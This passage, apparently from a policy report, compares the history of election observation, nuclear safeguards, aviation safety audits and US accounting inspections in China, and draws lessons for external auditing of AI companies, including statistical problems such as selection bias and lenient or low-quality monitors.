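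Kelley relied more on documents. She derived 13 predictions about how the norm emerged, when it took off, how it spread and whether governments came to believe in it. She checked them against UN votes, official statements, sanctions records and data on 177 countries since 1975, including 514 reports by monitors.

Her figures suggest that honest governments were the first to invite monitors. Countries with monitored elections gained an average of 6.1 points on the Polity scale of democracy in 1989 and 6.3 in 1990, but only 3.8 in 1991 and 2.2 in 1992, as less honest governments joined in. The share of autocratic governments inviting the major monitoring organisations rose from zero in 1987 to 60 percent in 1995. New sanctions aimed at promoting democracy peaked in 1991 and 1992, so governments seen as illegitimate faced a greater risk of sanctions just as monitoring spread. The Polity gains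 do not show that monitoring made countries more democratic, because a country in the middle of a democratic transition would probably both invite monitors and improve its score.

### Where the two accounts differ

Hyde and Kelley agree that the end of the Cold War raised the rewards for inviting observers, and that most governments that cheated began inviting them after honest governments had done so. They disagree about who started the practice and what made it spread.

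Kelley argues that election observation grew out of human rights principles that governments had been adopting since 1948, such as self-determination and the right to vote in genuine elections. Campaigners, international officials and Western leaders used these principles to argue for monitoring, and the collapse of communism strengthened their case. Hyde argues instead that leaders who wanted rewards began the practice themselves, and that advocates of democracy mattered only because they made the rewards larger.

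The evidence on how election observation began favours Hyde's account. International organisations refused the first invitations to observe, and the UN went on refusing for 33 years. They would be unlikely to have done so if they had been campaigning for observation. Even former American president Jimmy Carter, who became the best-known election observer, was reluctant at first.

The evidence on the take-off is more favourable to Kelley. In 1989 the United States and Britain proposed free elections with outside observers in every CSCE country. President George H. W. Bush proposed a UN electoral commission the following year. Most of the private groups active internationally had American funding. Hyde's view that the practice spread before the campaigning is hard to reconcile with Kelley's figures, which show that monitors attended fewer than a tenth of elections until 1987. Hyde also writes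 that campaigners at home and abroad had begun to press for observers by the mid-1980s. In Zambia, opposition groups and trade unions demanded observers in 1990, and President Kenneth Kaunda agreed the next year.

Still, campaigning alone does not explain why monitoring spread so quickly around 1990. Several Eastern European governments asked for observers in late 1989 and early 1990, before the CSCE agreed on its standing invitation, and their requests helped bring about that agreement. Kelley also credits this rush of invitations with pushing monitoring past its tipping point. The UN documents are weaker evidence of motive, because diplomats who supported monitoring for strategic reasons would also have talked about human rights. Hyde's account probably explains the first 25 years better, but the rapid spread around 1990 seems to require both accounts.

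### Leaders who invited observers and cheated

By Hyde's count, in about 35 percent of the elections observed between 1995 and 2005, at least one observer group seriously questioned the winner or the election's legitimacy. According to the signalling account, leaders who plan to cheat still invite observers because refusing would reveal their intent. General Fernando Matthei described a similar suspicion before Chile's 1988 referendum on military rule, which the government lost: "If the government's candidate wins, everyone will say it was fraud."

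Some leaders expected to win without much cheating and overestimated their popularity. Others lacked the skill or money to hide their cheating, and some had so little foreign support left that a bad report could hardly hurt them. In 1985, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines announced on television that he was inviting members of the US Congress to observe the election, and he dismissed talk of fraud as "sour grapes". A local group with 500,000 volunteers then helped expose the fraud in the 1986 election, and he fell from power. Kenneth Kaunda arrested opponents and accused foreign observers of conspiring to overthrow him, but he lost Zambia's 1991 election and stepped down.

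A government caught cheating by election observers could lose foreign aid. Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, refused observers in 2000 and admitted more than 300 in 2005. They praised the voting at first. His government then claimed victory before the official results were ready and banned protests, and 36 protesters died within a week. By January 2006 donors had halted more than $375 million in aid to the government's budget, though Meles stayed in power. The donors were reacting to the killings as well as to the observers' criticism, so it is impossible to say how much of the loss was due to the observers.

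The link between observation and aid is easier to see in Togo. Donors suspended most aid in early 1993 because the country's ruler would not allow a democratic transition. He called a multiparty election that year, but the main opposition candidates did not take part and most of the large observer groups withdrew before the vote. Observers judged the 1998 election far below international standards, and the 2003 and 2005 elections were similar. The European Union released some money in 2006 after a series of reforms, but resumed full cooperation only after a credible election in October 2007.

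Such cases are difficult to generalise from. Aid also falls when a country becomes richer and more democratic, so a drop in aid is not necessarily a punishment. Hyde found that a country's Polity score rose by 1.7 points on average when it invited observers, and that a negative report took away almost 1 point. But the people who compile the Polity scores use observers' reports as evidence, so this result is partly circular.

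### Those who refused

Hyde lists 14 countries, excluding established democracies, that had no observers at any national election between 2000 and 2006. One of them, Guinea, had invited the European Union, which declined. Cuba, North Korea and several others allowed no real competition, so no observer could have vouched for their elections.

Egypt let opposition candidates run for president for the first time in 2005 but kept foreign observers out, and the foreign press dismissed the election as an imitation. The United States had pressed President Hosni Mubarak to admit observers, but it continued to support Egypt because of its strategic importance. Iran and Malaysia, which also refused observers, depended little on Western aid, and their governments could win support at home by standing up to foreigners. Refusal damaged a government's reputation in all these cases, but the material penalty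 fell mainly on governments that needed Western support and had nothing else to offer in return.

Leaders also changed the way they talked about observers. In 1992 Georgia's leader, Eduard Shevardnadze, still explained why he would invite them, saying that only an elected government could win the world's support. By the mid-1990s, leaders who invited observers had mostly stopped giving reasons, while those who refused gave reasons for refusing. Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the only remaining candidate in Algeria's 1999 presidential election, told reporters that he would never accept foreign interference. Meles defended his refusal in 2000 as a matter of self-determination. By the late 1990s, inviting observers was a norm and not just a common practice.

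### The 2005 Declaration of Principles

Most governments had accepted election observation before observers agreed on how to do it properly. About 80 foreign groups went to observe Nicaragua's 1996 election, many with little preparation. In Zimbabwe in 2000, President Robert Mugabe's government turned away some groups and restricted others, and observers had no agreed rule for when to withdraw. Two American organisations the government had kept out condemned the election, while a group of southern African parliamentarians said it hoped for a similar electoral climate throughout the region.

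The Carter Center, which Carter had founded, then worked with the National Democratic Institute, another American group, and the UN's electoral office on a common standard. They consulted other observer organisations in Atlanta in 2003 and African election officials and citizen observers in Johannesburg in 2004, then held a final meeting in Brussels. Twenty-two organisations endorsed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation at the UN on 27 October 2005. The number later grew to 49, according to Bordewich and colleagues in a history written for the Carter Center.

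The Declaration defines observation as gathering information systematically, analysing it impartially and drawing conclusions from it. Observers must be free of conflicts of interest, may not take money from the host government and must disclose who funds them. It also sets nine conditions that a host should meet:

- It invites the observers early enough for them to see the important stages before voting day.
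- It gives them access to every stage of the election and to the technology used, without requiring them to sign non-disclosure agreements.
- They may speak to anyone involved, including disqualified candidates.
- They may travel anywhere in the country.
- They may publish their findings in full, however critical.
- The host does not choose the observers or limit their number.
- It accredits all who meet reasonable requirements.
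- It does not interfere with their work.
- It does not punish anyone who talks to them.

If a host breaks these conditions, observers have agreed-upon grounds for leaving. The Declaration is not legally binding, and the organisations that endorsed it wrote it for themselves. They meet every year to discuss how they apply it. They left out the phrase "free and fair" because it was too crude for a process with so many parts, but they did not settle which standards should replace it. Many of these organisations have since judged elections against the human rights treaties the host country has signed.

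### From elections to AI companies

Election observation shows that outside monitoring can become nearly universal without a treaty that binds every state, even while many of the monitored governments try to defeat it. Some governments asked for observers before any reputable organisation was willing to send them, and common standards came last. AI auditing could develop in the same order, and a company that wanted an audit might have trouble finding a respected auditor willing to do it.

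One successful case cannot show how often such a norm forms. Kelley compares election monitoring with UN human rights investigations in the same period. The human rights principles behind election monitoring applied just as much to how governments treat prisoners or minorities, yet by 2004 only fifty countries had given the UN's human rights investigators a standing invitation. She suggests that these investigations attract less attention than elections. Audits of AI companies could follow either path, and the history of elections is not enough to calculate the odds.

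Elections are also unusually easy to monitor. They are held every few years on dates that everyone knows in advance, so it is visible each time a government refuses observers. An AI company decides when to release a model and can change it afterwards. It may also use the model internally for months before outsiders know it exists, and during that time they cannot notice that an audit is missing.

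Foreign election observers also get a great deal of help from local voters, party representatives and journalists, who see much of what happens. The losing side has a strong incentive to report fraud. In Panama in 1989, Carter's delegation exposed a false result using an independent count from a representative sample of polling stations, which showed a large opposition victory. Inside an AI company, the only witnesses may be employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, and no opposing party has a right to observe.

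## Historical cases: nuclear, aviation and accounting inspections

Inspectors of nuclear plants, aviation authorities and accounting firms resemble AI auditors more than election observers do, because they depend on records and buildings that their hosts control, and the hosts often have genuine secrets to protect. Governments resisted inspection in all three fields and eventually accepted it, for different reasons in each.

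### How nuclear inspectors got in

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a body to share civilian nuclear technology while keeping it out of weapons. Its checks, called safeguards, at first covered only particular plants and materials, usually because the supplier had made inspection a condition of the sale. A country that built a reactor from its own designs and fuelled it with its own uranium had no obligation to accept inspections.

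India objected that safeguards would bind poor countries that needed foreign help and spare those that already had the bomb. The Soviet Union also opposed safeguards until about 1963, when it changed its mind, probably because it feared a West German bomb at least as much as the United States did.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made inspection a general duty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The five recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept inspection. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would exempt the leading developers from inspection.

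The hardest countries to persuade were industrial ones with no plans for a bomb. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would pass trade secrets to competitors, and that their nuclear industries would bear a burden that American and British firms escaped. Two concessions helped. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors, and Britain made a similar offer. Negotiators then wrote limits into the model for "comprehensive safeguards agreements", which the IAEA's board approved in 1971. Under these agreements, routine inspectors go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant, the host may reject individual inspectors, and the agency must protect commercial secrets. West Germany joined the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The limits won their consent but also left gaps in what inspectors could later detect.

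### Material accounting

Nuclear inspectors work much like stocktakers in a warehouse. They compare the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount they can measure. The difference is "material unaccounted for":

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should then hold 105 kg. Inspectors measure 104.2 kg, so 0.8 kg is unaccounted for.

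Whether 0.8 kg matters depends first on measurement error, because scales and chemical tests are never exact. Say the typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.3 kg for each of the two stock counts and 0.1 kg each for receipts and shipments. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the whole sum is:

√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.45 kg

If nobody had taken any material from the plant, the difference would be less than 0.9 kg about 95 percent of the time. The missing 0.8 kg is therefore unremarkable, although someone could still have taken material.

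Nuclear inspectors also compare the amount of missing material with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If a thief took 0.8 kg of plutonium, a tenth of a significant quantity, in each of ten years, inspectors who added the years together would see 8 kg missing against a typical error of about 0.6 kg. The error stays small because the closing count for one year is the opening count for the next, so most of the errors cancel.

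The method works less well in large plants. A factory that extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel and measures it to within 1 percent has a typical error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore adds seals, cameras and frequent visits so it knows where material has been between counts. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge".

AI has no quantity that is as easy to account for. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the stock, but if someone copies the weights of a model belonging to Corvane, the imaginary AI company, Corvane still has the original and an inventory would show nothing missing. Computer chips are easier to count, and so in principle is the computing power used to train a model. But the same computing power produces more capable models as training methods improve, so no fixed amount of it could serve the same purpose as the 8 kg. Capabilities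 also don't add up the way kilograms do, since ten copies of a model that cannot design a pathogen do not amount to one that can.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

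Iraq resisted the new inspections too. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September its forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not give up documents it had found.

The earlier inspectors correctly counted the material Iraq declared, but they failed because they had little means of looking for undeclared material. An AI auditor who tests only the models a company lists would have the same problem.

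The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which each country may choose to sign. Signatories must also report on uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and may wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of undeclared work. Under "managed access", the host can still cover equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial secrets, provided that it helps the inspectors answer their question another way.

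About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but Brazil held out, arguing that it should not take on new duties while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. Even after a crisis had exposed the weakness of the old rules, countries took six years to agree on new ones, and those were voluntary.

Better inspection did not guarantee that people would believe the inspectors. In March 2003 the IAEA correctly told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded the same month.

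### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times and might have produced more than it declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

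North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during talks with the United States, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

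Inspectors detected North Korea's violation early. In the signalling model's terms, the probability of detection was high, but the loss from refusing was too small. North Korea had few trading partners to lose, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions in 1993. The treaty also allows any member to leave with three months' notice.

Iran has not left, but inspectors cannot do most of their work there. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the first strikes. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

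Iran's last verified stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors should normally verify such material every month but have not done so for about a year and a half. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the first strikes, but the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

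This long gap makes the accounts less reliable. If inspectors returned and found 400 kg, they could not tell from a new count whether the missing 40.9 kg was under rubble or in a hidden store.

The two sides disagree about who is to blame. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state television's Press TV, reports the Iranian ambassador's argument that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented inspections and accused Iran of "stonewalling". In Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says Iran is legally obliged to grant access.

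Both sides have a point. Iran had accepted the obligation, and a government hiding a weapons programme would find the military threat a convenient excuse. But an attacker could use a list of where nuclear material is stored to choose targets. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran raised this worry in a letter to the agency and asked it to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what inspectors learned. Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than a refusal in peacetime would be.

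Iran may also have less to lose by refusing inspections now that it has already suffered the attacks that cooperation might have helped it avoid. It says it will resume full inspections when conditions permit. However, some members of parliament have registered bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Russian press report *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (Церковный, 2026).

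### Aviation: from American ratings to public audits

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner, Avianca Flight 52, ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The accident drew attention to how little anyone knew about the supervision of foreign airlines. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each government licenses and supervises its own airlines according to standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Governments were supposed to tell ICAO where they fell short, but nobody checked.

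In August 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether other countries' aviation authorities had the laws, trained staff and licensing procedures required by International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards. It did not inspect the airlines themselves. Under the rules eventually adopted, airlines from a country that fails may continue their existing flights to the United States under closer surveillance, but they may not add any. American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. In 1994, the FAA began publishing its ratings so that passengers could take them into account.

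A government could refuse an assessment, but then its airlines could not expand in one of the world's largest markets. The FAA gave poor ratings to large countries as well as small ones. It downgraded Mexico in 2010 and 2021 and India in 2014, and restored each rating after the authorities made changes.

The American programme had an obvious political weakness. One government was judging others against standards they had all agreed on, and its own airlines competed with those it held back. ICAO offered a more neutral alternative, which became stricter in stages:

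- In 1996 it began assessing countries that volunteered, and gave them confidential reports. This suited governments that wanted help without embarrassment, but a country with something to hide could simply not apply.
- In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities called for regular, mandatory audits of every member. ICAO's assembly agreed the next year, and the programme started in January 1999. Each government signed an agreement setting out how the audit would work, and other governments received a summary of the results.
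- In 2005 ICAO extended the audits from three areas (licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness) to nearly all its safety standards, because air traffic control, airports and accident investigation had remained largely outside them.
- In 2006 the aviation chiefs agreed that countries should let ICAO publish their results by March 2008, and that it would name those that did not consent.

The last step followed several plane crashes. A charter jet crash off Egypt in January 2004 killed 148 people, most of them French tourists, and more crashes followed in August 2005. European passengers learned that some governments had known of safety problems and kept quiet. In March 2006 the European Union published its first list of banned airlines, so governments that disliked ICAO's publicity now faced more damaging publicity from elsewhere.

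Naming the countries that withheld consent also made their silence easier to interpret. Under the voluntary scheme, nobody could tell a country that had never applied from one that had received a bad report. After 2008, a country that kept its results secret would appear on a public list, so its refusal would be visible, much as a government's refusal of election observers was by then.

Aviation audits have missed serious failures. The FAA gave Pakistan its top rating until 2020, and downgraded it only after the country's aviation minister revealed, following a fatal crash in Karachi, that about 260 pilots had dubious licences. The FAA's own supervision also failed. It had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An audit of an authority's procedures can show that it has licensing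 rules and trained inspectors, but cannot easily show that the inspectors are doing their job.

### Accounting: China and the American inspectors

The collapse of two American companies, Enron and WorldCom, revealed that their auditors had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects accounting firms. Its inspectors select some of a firm's past audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its conclusions. Foreign companies can sell shares in the United States, so Congress gave the board power over foreign auditors as well. The law's drafters said that leaving them out would have created a "significant loophole" in the protection of investors.

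The board now inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years it could not do so fully in China. Foreign governments have blocked inspectors with laws on state, banking and commercial secrets, data protection laws, and "gatekeeper" laws that require an auditor's papers to go through a local regulator, according to Skadden's *SEC Approves PCAOB Rule Establishing Framework for Determinations* (2021). China relied heavily on state secrecy (DLA Piper, 2022). By December 2012 the dispute had grown into a wider conflict with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, over whether audit papers were "state secrets" (ChinaFile, *China Versus the SEC*, 2012).

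Some of these secrets were probably real, since auditors' files on large state-owned companies may describe energy reserves, telecommunications and government customers. But a secrecy law that covers ordinary invoices also protects fraud. The PCAOB negotiated for more than a decade, during which China refused inspections and kept the benefits of American listings.

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented around $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. If a foreign government prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from fully inspecting a company's auditor for three consecutive years, the SEC would have to ban trading in that company's shares. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was preventing full inspections, which started the three-year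 period (PCAOB, 2021). *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022) reports that around 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, risked removal from American exchanges.

The threat worked within a year. China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an access agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB (2022) had three conditions for calling its access complete:

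- It alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Its inspectors would see complete audit papers and could keep the information they needed.
- They could interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

The board tested the agreement before declaring success. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PwC in Hong Kong. They chose types of audit that China had previously refused to open, including audits of large state-owned enterprises. They also added audits after the work had begun, and had documents transferred on two dates to see whether the authorities would meet the deadlines. In December the board announced that it had received everything it had asked for, without redactions.

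Both governments had made it easier to compromise. The agreement let inspectors view some sensitive details, such as personal information, but not copy them. Chinese officials stressed that inspectors would receive the papers through them and that they would take part in interviews, so they could present the arrangement at home as cooperation between regulators. A few weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but their departure also reduced the number of sensitive files that future inspections could cover.

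In its first reports, published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected and three of the four by PwC. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, not that the client's accounts were wrong. KPMG Huazhen told CNN (2023) that it accepted the findings and had taken steps to address them.

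For comparison, PCAOB's *Audits With Deficiencies Rose for Second Year In a Row to 40%* gives a rate of about 40 percent for all the audits it reviewed in 2022. If the true rate at the two firms had also been 40 percent, the chance of finding seven or more bad audits out of eight would have been:

8 × 0.4⁷ × 0.6 + 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.009

That is less than 1 percent, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But the inspectors had picked difficult audits, and audits by the same firm tend to share the same faults. The board also noted that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. The figures therefore suggest that a firm's work may be weak wherever nobody has inspected it, but they do not show that Chinese auditors were unusually bad. It is reasonable to expect that the work of uninspected AI companies may be weak too.

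Congress shortened the deadline from three years to two in December 2022, and access has continued. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a September 2025 speech, PCAOB acting chair George Botic reported that inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every firm in China and Hong Kong. He also described a possible way for companies to avoid them. About 70 companies based in mainland China had first sold shares in the United States that year, and most used auditors outside China. The board can also inspect those auditors, and some companies may have chosen them for ordinary reasons such as price, but Botic said the board would examine the pattern closely.

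In October 2026 Demetrios Logothetis became the first PCAOB chairman to visit China. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior financial officials in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as part of an effort to sustain the agreement while Washington scrutinises it more closely. After four years of inspections, China's continued consent is still not assured.

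### Crisis, market pressure, secrecy and publication

IAEA inspectors examine materials and sites, aviation auditors examine the government bodies that supervise airlines, and the PCAOB examines auditors. AI could have any or all of these arrangements, and Brundage and colleagues propose an ["auditor of auditors"] modelled on the PCAOB. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared American audit systems and found that they also vary in who picks the target, who pays, what the auditor may see, which standards apply and what happens afterwards. China and the United States mostly disputed two of these, the choice of target and access to papers.

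| | Nuclear safeguards | Aviation audits | Audit inspections in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Crashes in 1990 and 2004–05 | Enron and WorldCom; later Luckin Coffee |
| Loss from refusing | Nuclear supplies, suspicion, possible sanctions | Growth on American routes | Access to American stock exchanges |
| Protection for secrets | Agreed access points, managed access | Little needed for safety audits | View-only access to some details |
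| Publication | Summary conclusions; detailed reports confidential | Confidential at first, later public | Public reports with some parts omitted |

A crisis preceded each tightening of the rules, but the delay varied. The FAA acted two and a half years after the Avianca crash, while the PCAOB needed two decades to gain full access in China. Crises also shaped what inspectors were allowed to look for. Iraq's hidden programme led to searches for undeclared nuclear work, and the accounting scandals led to inspections of auditors. If the first large AI accident involved a stolen model, the audits that followed might focus more on security than on how models behave.

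Market pressure worked fastest where one country controlled access to something valuable and the penalty was automatic. Chinese officials had heard American complaints for years, but under the 2020 law, negotiators no longer decided whether to punish. The law also put indirect pressure on the Chinese government. Its decision put Chinese companies' listings at risk, which gave the country's business community a reason to want a settlement. As the market-access theory predicts, similar pressure should work on AI developers that need foreign customers and have little effect on others.

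In both the nuclear and accounting cases, negotiators reduced much of the objection about secrecy, which had looked fundamental, to practical questions about who could enter which rooms and which papers could leave them. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as showing the most sensitive information only to some of the auditors, at the company's offices. Iran's objection is harder to resolve, because no rule about copying documents would satisfy a government that expects a foreign air force to use the information in them. If governments come to treat AI laboratories as military targets, developers may have the same objection to telling foreign auditors where their data centres are and how they are protected.

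Aviation went furthest in publishing inspection results, perhaps because knowing that a licensing system is weak doesn't help an attacker much. ICAO has also audited airport security since 2002, but it restricts the detailed results because they could show a terrorist where to strike. AI audits produce both findings that are fairly safe to publish and findings that could help an attacker, so a single publication rule would suit them badly.

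The PCAOB's compromise offers another model. It publishes serious faults in individual audits immediately, but gives a firm a year to repair weaknesses in its quality controls and discloses them only if the firm fails to do so. This gives firms an incentive to improve but leaves investors uninformed for a year. In AI, developers would release several generations of models in that time.

### The cases that are missing

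These fields are well known because inspection eventually became established in them, so they make success look more likely than it is. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would endanger commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats, and the talks collapsed.

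That failure came despite a crisis, a widely accepted ban and a long negotiation. Biology also resembles AI more closely than nuclear technology does, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for medicine and for weapons, and a dangerous organism can be grown from a tiny sample, much as a model can be copied.

Studying only successful attempts to set up inspections can make a crisis seem more likely to lead to inspection than it is. Suppose governments had tried to set up inspections in 20 fields and succeeded in 3, each time after a crisis. If 12 of the 17 failures had also followed a crisis, only 3 of the 15 crises, or 20 percent, would have led to inspection. Nobody has the complete list of real attempts needed to calculate the true figure, and the attempts that governments abandoned early are the least likely to have left a record.

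## Statistical studies of monitors: bias, leniency and sanctions

Researchers can compare hundreds of elections, factories or countries to avoid generalising from a few famous successes. They can also look for patterns that no single case would show, such as whether auditors report fewer problems when the company they inspect pays them. However, most of these comparisons are not experiments. Governments and companies often decide for themselves whether to admit monitors, and their reasons may also explain the results.

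### The selection problem

Suppose 50 out of 100 AI companies invite auditors. Over the next year, 5 of those 50 have a serious security failure (10 percent), compared with 20 of the other 50 (40 percent). Audits appear to lower the failure rate by 30 percentage points. But careful companies are probably more willing to invite auditors in the first place. If 8 of the audited companies (16 percent) would have had a failure without an audit, the audits lowered the rate by only 6 points:

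observed difference = effect of monitoring + difference that already existed

−30 = −6 + (−24)

Nobody can observe the 16 percent, because the audited companies did not also go through the year without an audit. The bias can also make helpful audits look harmful. If regulators send auditors mainly to companies they distrust, the audited companies will have more failures than the rest.

Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing cases with similar recorded characteristics, such as countries with similar wealth and political histories, but unrecorded differences may remain. Following the same factory or country over time removes the bias from characteristics that stay constant. If monitoring begins on a known date, researchers can compare the periods just before and just after it, as long as nothing else changed at the same time.

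### When election observers excuse flawed votes

Kelley studied whether election observers excused bad elections by comparing their verdicts with a separate assessment of each election, drawn largely from the US State Department's annual human rights reports. Her dataset covers observers from 18 organisations up to 2004. She found that their verdicts depended on more than how well the election was run. Organisations made up of governments were more lenient than private groups, especially if many of their members were undemocratic. Observers were also more lenient towards countries that had close ties to the observers' sponsors, and towards those that seemed to be making progress towards democracy. They were more lenient after a violent campaign too, perhaps because they feared that criticism would cause more violence. And they gave more weight to blatant cheating on election day than to subtler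 manipulation beforehand.

Some of these motives are defensible. An observer who thinks a harsh report will start a riot has a good reason to write a mild one. But a reader who sees only the mild report will think the election was cleaner than it was.

The weakest assumption in Kelley's comparison is that the State Department's judgement is independent. American diplomats read observers' reports, and the United States has allies of its own. If diplomats and observers excused the same governments, the comparison would miss some of the leniency.

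Kelley also classed an organisation as "less critical" if it criticised fewer than half of the highly problematic elections it observed. *Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) recounts Kelley's finding that, between 1980 and 2004, countries with worse political rights were more likely to invite only less critical groups. This looks like auditor shopping, but Kelley compared only these two variables, so wealth or region might explain part of the pattern.

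Elections with high-quality observers were better on average than other elections, and more often led to a change of government. Kelley tried to reduce the selection problem by matching these elections with similar ones that had no observers, but she could not match them on leaders' intentions. A president who has already decided to hold a clean election may invite strict observers because he has little to fear from them. The result is consistent with observers improving elections, but experiments that send observers to randomly chosen polling stations provide stronger evidence.

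### Low-quality election monitors

Ten organisations observed Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the CSCE, said in a 42-page report that the country's laws and political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, called the election competitive and free in a ten-page report. A third organisation, GUAM, said the election had met international standards, including the OSCE's.

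Bush and colleagues wanted to know how common such praise had become and who invited the groups that gave it. They studied 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies. They started with lists in reports by the Carter Center and the European Union, then searched news and official websites for other observers, and found 141 organisations. They defined a low-quality monitor as one that is neither willing nor able to report fraud.

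Willingness and ability are hard to observe, so the study used two proxies. The first was whether an organisation had signed the 2005 Declaration of Principles, and 107 organisations had not. The second was whether more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages, which was true of 113 organisations. Reports by high-quality groups averaged 43 pages.

The two measures agree on 119 of the 141 organisations. Fourteen had signed the Declaration but seldom published a proper report, and eight had not signed but did publish. Both measures can misclassify a group. The parliamentary forum of the Southern African Development Community signed the Declaration, yet its early statements often leave out serious irregularities. A group that observes only one election may be honest but not have heard of the Declaration. The weakest assumption in the study is that signing a document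 or publishing a long report shows whether a monitor would report fraud. Kelley's measure of how often a group criticises bad elections is more direct, but it requires a judgement on every election.

Using the first measure, Bush and colleagues found low-quality monitors at about 23 percent of elections in 2000 and 39 percent in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors hardly changed, and by the end of the period it was about the same as the number with low-quality monitors.

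The usual explanation is that autocrats invite friendly observers to make a rigged election look clean. Bush and colleagues found only limited support for it. A country's own level of democracy did not consistently predict whether it hosted low-quality monitors, and democratic Botswana hosted them often. Foreign ties were better predictors:

| Characteristic of the country | Predicted chance of hosting a low-quality monitor |
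|---|---|
| Sends no exports to Russia | 42% |
| Sends 25 percent of its exports to Russia | 60% |
| Belongs to regional organisations with very autocratic members | 58% |
| Belongs to regional organisations with more democratic members | 37% |

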